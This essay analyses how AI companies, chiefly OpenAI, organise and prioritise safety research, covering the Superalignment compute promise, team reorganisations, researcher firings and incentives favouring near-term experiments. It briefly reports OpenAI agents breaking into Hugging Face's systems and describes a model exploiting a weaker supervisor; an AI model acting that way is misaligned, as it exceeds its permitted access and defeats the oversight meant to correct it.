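On the last reading, a small budget in the first ten months didn't break the promise. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI was saving most of the computing power for a team it was about to disband. Even on the middle reading, OpenAI promised less than it seemed to, because the amount was fixed in 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 total would be only about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year.

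In the summer of 2024, OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment, and Altman described it as covering safety work across the whole company. When OpenAI announced the commitment, it expected many teams to contribute, but it reserved the 20% for superintelligence alignment. It also said the new team's work was in addition to making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI counts ordinary product safety towards the 20%, it has changed the commitment.

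### After Superalignment

Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns, two of the paper's lead authors. Leike and Kirchner went to Anthropic, where Kirchner later helped run the experiment in which AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. Part of the plan for an automated researcher has therefore continued at a competitor.

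OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. A merger can help safety methods reach products, because the people who develop the methods work beside those who train the models. It also leaves long-term projects competing with the division's other work.

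OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work several times. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work by subject among existing teams. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each subject all report to its head of safety.

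OpenAI's Preparedness team mostly dealt with dangers from models that already existed or soon would, so its reorganisation is weak evidence about the company's willingness to pursue long shots. But a researcher planning a four-year project there has reason to consider how often the organisation around her might change.

### What pulls company researchers towards nearer work

Release schedules probably have the largest effect on ambition. A company has to test each new model before releasing it and can't wait for a theory before running the tests. If the work for each release takes a team six weeks, two releases a year leave it 40 weeks for other research, while six leave it 16. With six releases a year, a project that needs 120 free weeks takes seven and a half years instead of three.

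Accidents create urgent work too. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two events that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards in the summer of 2026: its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model showed signs of reaching the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise, but it suggests that a company will devote substantial resources to safety when the danger is immediate. This is good in itself, though it takes people and chips away from distant problems.

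Competition for computing power also makes it harder to run large experiments that won't produce useful results early, as the Superalignment team found when its requests for computing power were refused. But a theorist needs very little computing power unless she relies on AI agents, so the shortage can't explain why companies do so little theory.

Limits on publishing both help and hinder ambitious research. A company researcher doesn't need a conference paper every year to keep her salary, so she can work on something slow. But if she can't discuss it with outsiders, she gets less criticism and has less to show a future employer, and these losses matter most when the idea is unusual.

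A dispute in October 2026 shows how serious these limits can be. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called violations of its sensitive information policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) includes both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever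 account is right, work that depends on outsiders now looks riskier to employees than work they can do alone.

Promoting researchers for visible contributions should favour incremental work, because a better safety test has obvious users, unlike a half-finished theory. This is mostly an inference, since companies disclose little about how they promote researchers. Gross and Bergstrom's model even suggests that a company could support risky research better than academia does, because a manager can see how hard someone works on a project that fails, though the manager must still be willing to reward that effort.

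Stock has more effect on whether researchers leave than on what they work on. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million in shares that become hers in equal parts over four years. If she leaves after two years to try a long shot elsewhere, she gives up $1 million, or $3 million if the price has tripled. The shares also give her a personal interest in the company's commercial success.

Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. Such terms make other researchers less likely to hear why a company dropped an ambitious project.

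### What a company can offer a long shot

AI companies have advantages that no grant can match. They can pay for very large experiments, and their researchers can study the strongest models before anyone else, sometimes long before. Resolution accepts that joining a company would have solved its problems with security and access to models, and shown it what the companies plan to train. It also expects some of the most capable models to stay unavailable to outsiders for long periods.

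Salaried researchers can also keep their jobs when a project fails. OpenAI reassigned the Superalignment researchers when it ended their team, and nobody appears to have lost a job when it divided up the Preparedness work. But a company may still stop a project before its researchers have had time to find out whether it works.

Some long projects have lasted at AI companies. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks fully before it shifted to nearer-term goals, and Leo Gao was still pursuing full understanding at OpenAI after Google DeepMind's team had given it up. Learning from human feedback also grew out of company research that had no product to improve.

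Companies have done some theory as well. In 2025 two Google DeepMind researchers and Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a new form of debate between AI systems, designed to handle the complicated arguments that Beth Barnes's team had been unable to overcome. They proved that an honest debater can win under certain assumptions, though Irving still considers the problem unsolved.

### The charge of too few bets

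Resolution's founders believe that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They say that even someone who joins a company with a promise that she can pursue a different approach could find it hard to avoid urgent work on systems short of superintelligence. Their new organisation needs donors and recruits to find this persuasive, but Irving knows two of the companies well from working there.

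He told 80,000 Hours that the three leading companies have versions of the same strategy. They train a model to have a good character, use AI to help supervise stronger AI, and monitor the results closely. He said the companies hardly do any theory.

AI companies' published safety agendas mostly favour practical, experimental work. Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda favours methods that developers could quickly add to current training, because very powerful AI might arrive by 2030. Nearly all the research directions that Anthropic's alignment team recommended in January 2025 call for experiments, including those on testing, monitoring, interpretability and oversight.

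The published papers look more varied. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They found few or no papers in three areas: deliberately misaligned models built for study, safety among many interacting AIs, and systems designed to be safe from the start. They also doubted that the companies' incentives to work on these areas would grow much. The companies have since done a lot of research on deliberately misaligned models, so the range of topics can change. Published papers also leave out any research the companies keep private.

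The companies also carry out the shared strategy differently. According to Irving, Anthropic relies mostly on explanations of good character, with a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people.

But nine topics can still all fail for the same reason if they share an assumption. Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of solving alignment. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%. If they all require lessons from today's models to hold for superintelligence, and that has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 43%, and adding more such approaches can never raise it above 50%.

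The founders seem to be right that companies neglect theory, and partly right about the number of bets. The claim that the range has "collapsed" is harder to support, because it implies that the range used to be wider. The retreat from full interpretability at two companies is consistent with that claim, but the growth of research on misaligned models is evidence against it.

### Why companies prefer current models

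When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, explained that they were relying more on tests because they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and thought that experience with each model could show what to do next. This is a serious argument, since testing a model shows within days whether an idea helps, while a theorist can spend years on a danger that never appears. People who make this choice may still worry about superintelligence. Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that when an experiment in mid-2023 convinced him that reasoning models would scale, he and a colleague stayed at the office that night, wondering how to alert people to what was coming.

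Irving gives an explanation that depends less on deliberate choice. Machine learning researchers have spent decades watching experiments succeed, and each new success makes it harder for them to take other approaches seriously. He thinks they may be right, but that the field should pursue other approaches alongside experiments.

He has doubts about supervisors who are weaker than the model. If developers train a Go program only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. Its scores improve throughout training, so developers get no warning from them. A model that learns from human judgement could go wrong in the same way once it is better than its judges, and tests on a weaker model might not reveal the problem.

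### Steering and self-selection

If company researchers mostly run experiments on current models, their employers may have steered them towards this work, or they may have joined because they already believed in it. The remedy depends on the reason. If a funder pays researchers to leave, those whose employers steered them will change direction, but those who believe in experiments will do much the same work anywhere.

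Irving suspects an "evaporative cooling" effect, in which people who distrust the companies' approach leave and those who remain are more confident in it. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers who expect good behaviour to carry over to stronger models and 50 who doubt it. If 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters leave each year, and nobody replaces them, 36 believers and 17 doubters will remain after three years. The believers' share rises from 50% to 68% without anyone changing their mind or a manager giving an order.

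Some of these differences are older than the companies' present strategies. Irving says that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were arguing about generalisation in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise well as it grew. Experience made Irving more doubtful. Around 2022 he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Newer models generalise better, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on this generalisation as much as the companies do.

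Both effects appear in the Superalignment team's history. Its leaders chose an experimental plan themselves, before anyone refused them chips, and Leike took up similar work at Anthropic. Irving has likewise pursued debate at OpenAI, DeepMind, the British government and now Resolution. Senior researchers like these seem to choose employers that suit their ideas. The refused chip requests and the reassignments, however, are clear cases of steering, and junior staff probably experience more of it because they have less say over their projects.

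Comparing researchers' projects before and after they change employers would help separate the effect of corporate pressure from that of researchers' own beliefs. Resolution will provide one such test, since it is hiring from the same small pool of experienced people as the companies. If its researchers also shift towards urgent problems despite having no product to release, much of what looks like corporate pressure may come from the belief that superintelligence is only a few years away.
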